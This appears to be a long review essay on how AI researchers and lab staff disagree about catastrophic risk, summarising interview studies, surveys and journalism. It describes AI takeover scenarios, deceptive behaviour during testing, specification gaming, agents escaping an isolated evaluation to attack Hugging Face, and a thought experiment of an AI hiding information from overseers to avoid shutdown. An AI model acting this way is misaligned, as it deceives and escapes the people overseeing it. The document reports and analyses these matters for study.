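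So developers notice new dangers, at least when these threaten the product. Lee and colleagues found much less attention to wider effects such as job losses, and participants tended to rank a risk by its possible effect on the agent's performance, user adoption or the company's legal position. One put off dealing with the danger that an agent might exploit people's trust because it came later in the product plan. Twenty-two said that safeguards added engineering costs.

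People who put present harms first can reasonably reply that their worries match what goes wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks developers describe with harms in the news, and finds that a lack of capability or robustness accounts for most of the safety problems in both. Experts, however, disagree widely about the far future. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe run from effectively zero to 99%, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses a survey to study why. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work together on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

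Some present-day precautions should also help restrain much more capable agents, provided those agents cannot get around them. Seven of the IBM developers made their agents ask a person to approve or revise certain actions, and nine limited the data or tools an agent could reach. However, Lee and colleagues found that developers lacked reliable ways to check whether their safeguards worked.

Grace answers those who distrust forecasts by arguing that policy cannot avoid them, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology is already a bet on how much good and harm it will do. Putting present harms first is also a bet. It works if new dangers first appear as small failures that leave developers time to respond, like the attempt to delete the root folder, but not if a danger appears without warning, or if the early failure doesn't threaten the product and nobody has time to fix it.

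## The view that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe

Safety researchers who fear a catastrophe often doubt that small failures will give people enough time to respond. Engineers made flying safer partly by learning from crashes, but a mistake in the first AI system able to do most human work might be too large to recover from. The most familiar version of this fear is a takeover by a misaligned AI. In this scenario, someone builds a very capable system whose goals differ slightly from what its makers intended. It may behave well during testing so that nobody changes those goals. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would help it achieve almost any aim, so it tries to take control. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

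McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. The interviewees' most common explanation of how AI could cause an existential disaster was misalignment, which seven people accepted at least partly. But McLean met more opposition to this view than he had expected, and he concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might think.

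### Seventeen interviews

McLean has a doctorate in theoretical particle physics and works in communications at FAR.AI, a non-profit that does alignment research. He conducted the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose people for their varied opinions and backgrounds, their seniority and how easily he could reach them. They included researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a law professor, a grant-maker, a campaigner for a pause in AI development and the chief executive of FAR.AI. Most spoke under their own names, which is rare in this literature. Readers can therefore compare their answers with their later views, although people may speak less freely on the record.

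McLean approached some staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much to develop the takeover argument, but none were available to interview. Several interviewees criticised MIRI.

The interviewer asked participants what the first human-level AI would look like and when it would arrive, defining human-level AI as able to do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. He also asked whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what the safety community would have done if it had prevented one, which research would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the community had made. He wanted participants to rely on their own understanding and not defer to others. They often disliked his definition and answered a slightly different question, so their answers are not fully comparable.

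| Topic | More common view | Less common view |
|---|---|---|
| First human-level AI | Much like today's large language models (7) | Quite different from them (4) |
| Very fast progress once AI can do AI research | Likely (4) | Unlikely (1) |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | Accepted at least partly (7) | Rejected (2) |
| Regulation as a way to prevent catastrophe | Important (7) | Not enthusiastic (2) |
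| Reverse-engineering the inside of AI models | Among the most promising research (6) | Negative opinion (2) |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | Harmful (3) | Worthwhile (1) |

The numbers count only people who brought up a point, so none of these rows adds up to 17.

Two of the seven who expected human-level AI to resemble language models had a practical reason for concentrating on them, which was that researchers can study how existing systems go wrong but can't experiment on a kind that nobody has invented. But Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, thought developers might run out of training data before language models reached human level. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He also compared giving Google an unlimited supply of human-level language models to letting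 it hire an unlimited number of graduates, and thought the company would soon run out of people to supervise them.

The strongest systems of late 2026 are still built around large language models, with more training and tools that let them work as agents. So far this favours the seven, although no system yet meets McLean's definition.

People who expected very fast progress thought the turning point would come when AI could do AI research, the subject of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. David Krueger, who later co-wrote that study, thought it highly plausible that the world could go from nearly normal to having uncontrolled superhuman AI in under a month. Ajeya Cotra, a grant-maker, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

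### How the catastrophe might happen

A common objection to the takeover story is that a computer program can't do much in the physical world. Gleave replied that even an AI no more capable than himself could be dangerous if it could copy itself and run cheaply. He asked McLean to imagine a thousand copies of one person working constantly. He said the team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably had no more than 100 members.

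Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought the story of AI takeover relied on outdated assumptions. Earlier writers had imagined AI as a genie that follows the words of a request and ruins its purpose. But a person can ask a language model for a small program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. Turner considered a takeover possible mainly because some human might ask for one. The ability of language models to understand what people mean is a good argument against the genie, but a weaker one against a system that understands its makers and has different goals, because such a system might also handle ordinary requests well until it had a chance to do otherwise.

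Other interviewees described disasters without anything like a coup. Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that hardly needed people, who would end up in something like a wildlife reserve ("We get Australia"). Most interviewees used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Filan's scenario would still qualify. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%. Most people can now earn something from their work, which limits how poor the average person can become, and she feared that AI would remove that limit.

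Gillian Hadfield, the law professor, worried that if AI systems in banking or law could not follow social and legal rules, people would stop trusting the institutions that used them, much as depositors abandon a failing bank. She imagined people staying at home and growing their own food, and thought the lost trust would be very hard to rebuild.

Four people suspected that whatever happened would be too complicated for any such story to capture, and McLean often had to press for a plausible example. Holly Elmore, the pause campaigner, thought the burden of proof lay with the optimists. Unless she knew why AI could not cause a disaster, she would assume that it could.

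Because of these differences, two people can both say that AI might cause an existential catastrophe and still want opposite policies. Belrose wanted companies to release their models openly so that elites would not control AI, while another interviewee thought the main existential threat was misuse of openly released models. The differences also affect which safety measures would help. A test that catches a deceptive model would not address the inequality that concerned Belrose.

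### How strong the researchers think the evidence is

McLean avoided detailed technical argument. The interviews for Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), written for AI Impacts, the group that ran Grace's survey, were mainly about evidence. Hadshar's team spoke to six researchers working on existential risk from AI and to no sceptics, because they thought specialists would know the evidence best. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* acknowledges that the interviewees had an incentive to see the evidence as stronger than it was.

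Most of them nevertheless called the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative or uncertain. Hadshar found that the evidence varied widely across the different parts of the argument.

- Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat race. It learned to circle and collect points, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing. Researchers had collected more than 70 such examples.
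- Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training and departs from it later. One agent trained in mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner, not to the cheese. Hadshar found only demonstrations of this kind and no harm in the real world.
- Power-seeking means gaining or keeping power in ways the designers did not intend. Mathematical proofs show that it would serve many goals in simplified models, but Hadshar knew of no public example of a misaligned AI doing it.

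In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years at around 10%. She said that about 60% of the weight in her thinking came from conceptual arguments and 40% from examples, though she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit." In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, gave an estimate of 1 to 10% by 2100 and attributed only about half of existential risk from AI to misalignment.

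AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* describes the most worried of the published interviewees, an anonymous computer science professor on the alignment team of a major lab. The professor put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and of permanent human disempowerment at 85%. They mainly feared that competition would turn our descendants into something alien and that AI would speed up the change. Evidence about current systems mattered little to them.

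They also agreed with critics that the evidence was weaker than governments normally require for expensive policies. They remained convinced because they thought their judgement had been reliable, accomplished people shared the belief, and the counterarguments were poor. Agreement among accomplished people would count for more if they had reached it independently, but four of McLean's interviewees thought too many people in AI safety adopted the views of a few leaders. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues also describes heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk that everyone comes to think alike.

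Evidence from real systems has grown since 2023. The press release for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security leaders, refers to recent cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control of frontier models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored.

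According to the theory of instrumental convergence, an agent will seek access it should not have if that access helps with some other goal, even if it does not want power for its own sake. These agents did that, though they were not trying to rule anything, and a sceptic could call their behaviour specification gaming on a larger scale. The incident makes Hadshar's third point much less speculative, but it does not show how far such behaviour would go in a more capable system.

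### What the work is for

When McLean asked how the safety community might prevent a catastrophe, eight people emphasised technical solutions, seven regulation, and six the spread of safety tools and a safety mindset among developers. The most popular research area was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Four people favoured black box evaluations, which involve testing a model's behaviour without looking inside it.

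Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, saw deception as the main danger and thought only interpretability could rule it out fairly reliably. Developers can change how they train a model to make deception less likely, but they can't tell whether the change helped without seeing inside the model. Cotra thought the field should shift effort towards black box tests, which might achieve 85% of what was needed. She said interpretability might in principle achieve all of it, but researchers had made little progress on it and might not have enough time. Their disagreement depends partly on how much time is left before dangerous systems arrive.

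Safety research can also make AI more capable, for example by showing developers why a model fails. Cotra accepted this tradeoff. She compared developers to people driving in fog over ground with spikes, a cliff and piles of gold. Clearing the fog would let them drive faster towards the gold, but if the fog stayed, they would probably hit the spikes. Several others rejected McLean's question about whether their work might speed up AI, because they thought almost any useful safety research might.

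*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports similar preferences from a larger survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Nearly all were recruited through LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research appears, with a $40 charity donation offered for each eligible response. Respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theory. In general, they did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that its research covered the plausible approaches well.

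Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had worked on alignment for two years or more, so many of them were new to the field they were judging. Berg and his co-authors, who work for AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, took the respondents' pessimism as support for such approaches. It could equally mean that the problem is hard whatever approach people take.

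More than 60% of survey respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, whereas three of McLean's interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause and only one supported it. The two studies sampled different people and asked different questions. Turner told McLean he would prefer slower progress but regarded the pause proposals as a panicked response to baseless fears. He could have agreed with the survey statement and still been counted among the interviewees who opposed campaigning for a pause.

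The survey also asked people to guess what their colleagues thought. Most did not expect AGI within five years but believed that the community did. They guessed that others would see safety and capability research as incompatible, when most did not. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI arrives than they expected others to be. People seem to have kept misjudging each other's views. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, from July 2026, reports that people had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood.

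### Mistakes they see in their own field

The most common complaint McLean heard, from nine people, was that the field relied too much on long, abstract arguments. Turner gave the example of the claim that training an AI with rewards inherently makes it want reward itself. He called this entirely mistaken, though he allowed that some systems trained this way might behave much like that. Jamie Bernardi said that modern AI gets its abilities from enormous amounts of human data, so if it seeks power, it may have learned to do so from people. Hubinger defended the older theoretical work. He said that researchers had no capable general models to experiment on at the time, but that experiments had since become the best use of effort.

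Eight people called the field too insular. They wanted more contact with universities and social scientists, and more respect for people who work on AI ethics. Gleave observed that preventing a model from producing toxic text is a good test of whether anyone can align it, and that both groups want independent audits. Hadfield thought computer scientists wrongly treated human values as a fixed list, whereas social scientists think people continually create norms through their behaviour towards one another.

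The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research persisted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers in which researchers in each field mostly connected with others in their own field, and the links between the two fields were fragile.

Five interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing, even though worry about AI safety had played some part in the founding of all three. Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong. Three people also found the AI safety community too close to the labs, whose staff have a stake in their employer's success and may have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Richard Ngo criticised the community for seeking money,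 influence and secrecy. Outsiders can't easily tell a group that gathers power for good reasons from one that simply wants power, and Ngo thought more openness would earn more trust.

### Turning a speculative danger into a job

Safety researchers cannot observe an AI takeover, so they have to find something they can study. Gil Eyal, a sociologist at Columbia University, and Anna Thieser examine how they do this in *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's annual meeting in August 2026. Eyal and Thieser analysed a selection of technical experiments, mapped who collaborates with whom on safety publications, and read job advertisements.

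The experiments make speculative risks tangible in four ways, called behavioural signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. A researcher might build a small artificial office in which a model can earn a higher score by lying to its supervisor, then record how often it lies. One clear lie would prove that such behaviour is possible, but not that the model would lie in a real office. Hadshar raised a similar doubt about the maze experiment, where the training and testing conditions differed very obviously.

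The publication network depends on people with hybrid credentials, who connect universities to companies. Hilton's career gives an idea of how people move between these settings. He did research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and was at a non-profit when AI Impacts interviewed him. He told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" at OpenAI even as its commercial side was starting up.

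Eyal and Thieser analysed 168 job postings from the careers site of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact. According to the announcement for their talk in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), the ideal candidate is academically rigorous but innovative in the way industry is, independent but collaborative, and technically expert but good at communicating. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs*, which covers three years of advertisements from the same site, also found that employers often wanted research skills together with management, information security, software engineering or policy, but that research and technical skills mattered little for leadership positions.

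Eyal and Thieser describe AI safety as a "space between fields," where universities, companies, non-profits and governments can trade skills, money and prestige without first agreeing on what safety is. They don't interpret the vague job descriptions as a sign of immaturity or deception. Their account helps explain how the field grew even though, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe, no consensus emerged about which research belongs to it. A flexible definition makes it easier to hire and collaborate, but it also makes it harder to tell whether anyone is reducing the danger. Some respondents to the AE Studio survey complained that unclear standards could reward people who communicate well over people who make progress.

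### What can be learned from people already convinced

Everyone McLean interviewed accepted, at least to some extent, that AI is an existential risk, so his sample, like Hadshar's, cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. The same is true of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which was conducted before a 2026 summit on existential security. The 59 attendees who responded gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would become extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. A commenter on the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become safety leaders.

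The concessions in these interviews are more informative than the probabilities. A sceptic who calls the evidence speculative may not know it well, but the lab researcher who also called it speculative works on alignment and believes the danger is very great. The disagreements are informative too, because they arose among people who accept that there is some risk. Including people who reject the risk altogether would have widened them.

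People who believe misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe can also worry about other harms. For the University of Tartu master's thesis *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, Jõemaa compared interviews with five members of online alignment communities to five public interviews with well-known figures. The community members expected unintended consequences to become the bigger risk, but they also worried about existing misuse such as deepfakes. Jõemaa identified the concentration of power as an underexplored theme.

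Researchers who worry about AI disagree about how worried to be. Krueger, whom McLean interviewed in February 2024, has since said in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher joining Harvard's Kennedy School, told Shapira in a video interview that he was relatively unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence. He is more concerned that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI. He would prefer less alignment research but wants taxes and regulation to restrain the frontier labs.

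## The view that AI is dangerous but worth building

Some people work for the companies building advanced AI even though they think it could do enormous harm. They may expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, or think that others will build it if they don't. They may believe that careful people should lead the field, or that they can study the best models only from inside a lab. Some also want a share of the wealth.

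### What lab researchers told Jasmine Sun

The fullest recent account of these reasons comes from Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption." She explained her method in an 80,000 Hours podcast that Qureshi recorded with her on 4 June 2026. She would talk off the record for an hour with a researcher from a frontier lab, who might be a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, and ask about AI, its effects on the world and how hopeful they felt. Sun describes these conversations as almost "AI ethnographies", although they sound closer to semi-structured interviews.

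When asked what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old, someone in an ordinary American state who gets Bs at school and seldom thinks about AI, almost everyone said they had no idea. They thought few jobs would be left for that person, whether they were libertarians, leftists or uninterested in politics. Sun says the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace workers on a huge scale within a few years, whatever they think will happen later.

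Sun then asked why they were building AI. Hope for a much better world was probably the most common answer, but many also thought the path of technology was fixed, and some wanted to protect their own position. Sun said it was not uncommon for lab researchers to see about a 10% chance of AI killing everybody. She said she probably wouldn't build it if she believed that.

Sun's account is journalism, and she has published no transcripts. She has not said how many researchers she spoke to or how she chose them, so it is unclear how many people "almost everyone" covers. She reports more than 50 interviews over two and a half months in *notes on AI, labor, and China* (jasmi.news), but those were for a New York Times essay and included economists and policy experts. Her friends may also worry about job losses more than their colleagues do.

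Confidentiality probably made people more candid. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) reports that industry sources were more worried about jobs in private but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic." If that is typical, on-the-record interviews such as McLean's could understate how worried lab staff are, at least about subjects that might embarrass an employer.

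### The benefits could be vast

Many lab researchers hope that AGI will cure diseases, make goods extremely cheap and free people from demeaning work. To justify building AGI now, they must assume that the gains would reach most people and outweigh both the disruption and the chance of something worse. If those assumptions hold, delay also does harm, because some people will die of diseases that an earlier cure would have treated.

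Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10 and 25%. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, published online by If Anyone Builds It as a supplement to a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, compares this with bridge building. Engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, so Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit.

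A lab researcher could answer that people with fatal diseases can't wait for cures the way a town can wait for a bridge while engineers check the design. That is a serious reply, but it depends on there being no slower, safer way to get the cures. It also leaves out the people who would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Sun doubts that those people want what the labs are offering. Many AI researchers she knows look forward to endless leisure on a universal basic income, while most Americans want a job.

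The assumption that the gains will be shared also depends on decisions lab staff don't control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that whether AI creates a permanent underclass is "basically a societal choice". He wants much higher pay for teachers and nurses, and many more such jobs. When Sun wrote in April 2026, Anthropic had not published a set of economic policies it supported.

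### Somebody will build it anyway

Sun calls the belief that AGI is coming whatever anyone does "techno-determinism". Employees who reason this way expect that if they resigned, the company would soon replace them with someone nearly as good, so leaving would change little except their own lives. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that many people there are "just cogs in the machine." Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him.

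To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who each produce 100 units of progress a year. One resigns because she thinks the work is dangerous, and her replacement produces 95. The lab loses 5 units out of 100,000, or 0.005%, so she has given up her salary and influence to delay a year's progress by about 26 minutes.

If 200 researchers resigned together and every replacement produced 95 units, the lab would lose 1% of its output. But the lab would soon run out of people who can nearly match a frontier researcher. If it found 50 replacements who produced 95 units, 50 who produced 70 and 100 who produced 40, it would lose 7,750 units, or about 39 per resignation instead of 5. That is almost 8% of its output, so a year's progress would take about a month longer.

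So the researcher can be right that leaving would change almost nothing, and 200 people can each reason the same way and all stay. Even if all 200 left, they would only slow one lab. Rivals would carry on, and if the 200 went to work for a rival, the industry would lose very little. But governments might take notice of 200 resignations, while they would probably ignore one.

It is hard to tell how replaceable people are. Sun cites $100 million pay packages as evidence that very few researchers have this much influence over frontier AI, which counts against the idea that anyone can be replaced. But a company with billions of dollars at stake might pay that much for someone only 5% better than the next candidate.

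Similar reasoning about replacements had already shaped career advice in effective altruism. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), describes a 2013 paper by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. He estimated that taking a morally ambiguous job to get rich and give money away could do 40 times as much good as working for a charity. He assumed that the donor would pay for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the donor would otherwise have joined, which gives a factor of 20. He doubled this to 40 by assuming that half the good the donor would have done in the charity job would have happened anyway. Hao calls these numbers arbitrary.

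The last assumption is a problem for safety researchers who use the "built anyway" argument. If a replacement would do nearly as much harm as they do, that person might also do nearly as much safety work. The researchers need some reason to think they are easy to replace in the harmful part of the job but hard to replace in the useful part. This is possible, since a lab might find plenty of good engineers but few who care about safety.

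If Anyone Builds It grants that personal incentives explain some of what happens at the labs, but gives more weight to people getting used to extreme risk, being too optimistic about a favourite solution, and accepting the arguments about risk without really feeling them. It adds that researchers now often say China will build AGI first if they don't, a reason people did not give when OpenAI began. Its supplement presents this as a guess about motives. A reason adopted late may still be a good one, and competition is much fiercer now than in 2015.

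### Careful people at the front

Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable may still care who builds it. Sun observes that so few people shape frontier AI that their personal beliefs can decide what a company builds and who may buy it. She sees Anthropic as a bet on this idea, citing its refusal to let its model Mythos be used for mass surveillance or to sell to Chinese companies, even though the market would reward doing both. A careful company at the frontier could also develop cheap safety measures for others to copy and show regulators which rules are practical.

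People who make this argument have to assume that careful leaders will stay careful under commercial pressure, and that one more competitor won't make the race much more dangerous. The second assumption is more doubtful, and McLean's interviewees who regretted that the big labs existed would probably reject it.

One argument for doing safety research at a lab is that the most worrying behaviour may appear first in the most capable models, in which case people who can't examine those models will be studying outdated problems. Another is that a discovery about training makes a model safer only if the people who train the model use it. Some of the work would also be hard to do anywhere else. Carlsmith (2025), for example, explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a large funder of AI safety work to help design Claude's character and the documents that describe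 it.

Others weigh practical matters. When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini joined Anthropic in 2025, he wrote that he was better at doing research himself than at advising others, which suited a frontier lab. He also thought the choice was easy to reverse, because he could leave after two months if the job went badly, whereas he would have felt bound to a new non-profit for two or three years. Leaving may be harder for someone who has come to depend on the salary and the company's shares.

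### A stake in the future

The most self-interested reason starts from the same forecast of job losses. If machines will soon do most work, wages will give ordinary people little power, and only those who own part of an AI company will keep any. Someone who believes this has little time to acquire a share, and a job at a lab is one of the few ways to do it. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, told Sun that his peers see this year as a "last chance to be a part of the innovation."

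Sun told Qureshi that the "permanent underclass" is in many ways an edgy joke, and that most people do not literally believe in it. Most economists and AI experts do not expect it either. But she takes the joke seriously because it affects where people work. Young workers often told her they had sought a lab job specifically because they feared being trapped. A friend studying AI at Berkeley said that about half of her doctoral cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI labs.

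This is a reason to take the job, but it doesn't show that AI is worth building, since someone could accept it and still wish that nobody were building AGI. It also applies only to some disasters, because shares would be useless after human extinction. If the belief draws researchers from universities and independent organisations into a few companies, it could also contribute to the concentration of power that they fear.

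Sun reports that Anthropic staff have committed billions of dollars of their own wealth to non-profits, many of which work to prevent AI catastrophes. This resembles MacAskill's old advice to earn money in order to give it away, but these donors' employer helps to create the danger that their donations are meant to reduce.

### People who do not mind losing control

Sun also met a few people who were indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, or who preferred that they did not. She calls their position "successionist-lite". One man at a conference told her that everyone else there was worried about humans after AGI, while he worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. Another said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year.

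She called both men influential in AI but did not say that either worked at a lab, and she doubts that such views are common at labs. Qureshi suggested that such talk might be posturing, and Sun agreed that she has to allow for exaggeration. But some prominent researchers have said similar things in public. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

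These people disagree with safety researchers more about values than about facts. Two people could agree on how likely AI is to take over but disagree about whether there is a reason to prevent it.

### Karen Hao's reporting from OpenAI

Hao's work on OpenAI covers a longer period than Sun's and is better documented, but it concerns only one company. Early in 2020, after three days in OpenAI's office, she reported a gap between what the company said publicly and how it operated in private. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarised her account and noted the quasi-religious standing of the company's charter, its statement of principles. Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* that staff voted every year, mostly for fun, on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates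 varied widely, but half thought it would probably come within 15 years.

OpenAI employees did not necessarily mean the same thing by AGI. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalls a joke from that time that every employee would define AGI differently. A shared belief in something so vague can unite people who would disagree about the details.

For the book, Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and drew on company memos and Slack messages. The Nation (2025) notes that the company gave her little direct access. Former employees may have been more willing to talk than contented employees, which could make the conflicts look sharper. The documents help guard against this bias, and Sun's conversations lack such evidence.

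*Gods and Demons* describes a split at OpenAI that grew out of its "Safety clan", which took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation very seriously. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left after disagreeing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about how seriously to take it. They also objected to Altman's conduct, including his lack of openness about a deal with Microsoft, which Amodei saw as immoral and potentially dangerous to humanity.

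After they left, people began to call the two sides Doomers and Boomers. Doomers wanted to slow AI down or, as in Amodei's case, to develop it quickly while limiting its use. Boomers wanted both development and use to go as fast as possible, and some of them identified with effective accelerationism, which began largely as a joke about effective altruism. Hao argues that both sides nevertheless increasingly treated AGI as inevitable, and that both thought people like themselves should control its development.

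Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was an extreme example of someone who combined belief in the technology with fear of it. In 2023 he told his team that "we’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to published excerpts of the book reported by Fortune (2025). He thought governments would want AGI so badly that its makers would need protection. He kept working towards it and left OpenAI the following year.

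Sun heard something similar in 2026 from people at several labs. They disagreed about politics and about how dangerous AI was, but many took its arrival for granted. Sun heard much more than Hao about job losses and personal wealth, perhaps because the technology had become far more capable and the companies far richer, or perhaps because she was asking about work. According to Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, Hao presents belief in AGI as the ideology of an empire, much as Christianity was for colonial powers. A reporter with that view may notice fervour more readily than ordinary working days.

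### Should safety researchers work at the labs?

Some critics of the labs think even safety researchers should not work there. Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives four reasons. Safety methods can't catch up with systems that other engineers keep making more complex. Techniques for inspecting and aligning a model also make it easier to sell. Competition changes a company after people have joined it, and managers can then order safety staff to do work they didn't join to do. Visible safety research helps a lab recruit idealistic people and reassure politicians. Ellen adds that long hours among equally well-paid colleagues are bad for anyone's judgement.

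Hao's history supports the second reason. She notes that OpenAI's research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow, began as safety work, as did its research on code generation and on training models with human feedback. Together, these lines of research led to the products that made the company successful, and many Doomers felt that Altman had turned their work against its purpose.

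People who replied to Ellen argued the opposite. One said that if safety-minded people refuse lab jobs, less skilled applicants with less interest in safety will fill them, and the labs will go on much as before. This person also argued that beliefs in an organisation tend to converge, so an employee who keeps explaining why the technology is dangerous can change what colleagues think. Worried staff might even do more good outside the safety team, the same person thought, because they would see more of what the company was developing and managers would find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a member of the safety team.

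Insiders can also warn the public. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* mentions an OpenAI whistleblower who testified to a US Senate committee, and says that a wide range of people respect the opinions of former lab employees. Ellen had earlier complained of not knowing of any lab researcher who had blown the whistle. Insiders can give such warnings only if they are willing and able to speak, and companies have also dissolved safety teams, which leaves fewer people in a position to know about dangers.

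Ellen's strongest point is about organisations that give career advice, such as 80,000 Hours, which lists lab jobs, including some outside safety, on a board for people who want to do good. A staff member replied that working at a lab can be the best career step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. The website also warns readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen doubted that many people read the warning before clicking on a job.

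An individual may reasonably say that one application makes no difference, but an adviser with thousands of readers can't say the same of its advice, which affects many applications at once. If 80,000 Hours told its readers to avoid the labs, the labs might have to hire people who care less about safety, or they might struggle to hire enough good people. Which of these happened would depend largely on how many capable applicants never read such advice, and neither side of the exchange estimates that number.

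## Why AI researchers disagree about catastrophe: knowledge or outlook

Some researchers at frontier labs see a one in ten chance that AI will kill everybody, while equally skilled researchers put the danger close to zero. One explanation is that the sceptics have not encountered the arguments. Researchers can train models without reading about AI takeover, so they may know the idea only from films and reject a version that no safety researcher believes. In that case, better explanations should narrow the gap. The other explanation is that the two sides disagree about what AI is. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool and someone who thinks of it as a new kind of agent can each read the same paper as confirming their own view, so more information would not change their minds.

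### Ninety-seven interviews in early 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for forty to sixty minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and added five whom others had recommended. Random selection is rare in interview studies. It avoids relying on participants to suggest people they know, though those who declined may still have differed from those who agreed. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 38 were doctoral students and nine in ten were men.

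Most interviewers in this field try not to influence the answers, but Gates put arguments to people and asked whether they were valid. Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. Three-quarters said at some point in the interview that it would. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% in 50 to 200 years, and some gave more than one answer. Another 22% thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see how the progress being made at the time would lead there.

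Gates then asked participants to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn instructions like these into a formula that a system can optimise. The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will therefore fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

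In the second argument, the AI notices that its plans fail when people switch it off. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it leaves out whatever might make them object. It avoids being stopped because that would prevent it from doing its job, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

Fifty-five of the 95 people who responded to the first argument accepted it at some point, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the second, or about 60% each time. Fewer accepted both (44% among academics). These figures are generous, because anyone who ever called an argument valid was counted as accepting it. Fifty-eight people also called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both within the same hour. Many participants were evidently working out what they thought as they spoke.

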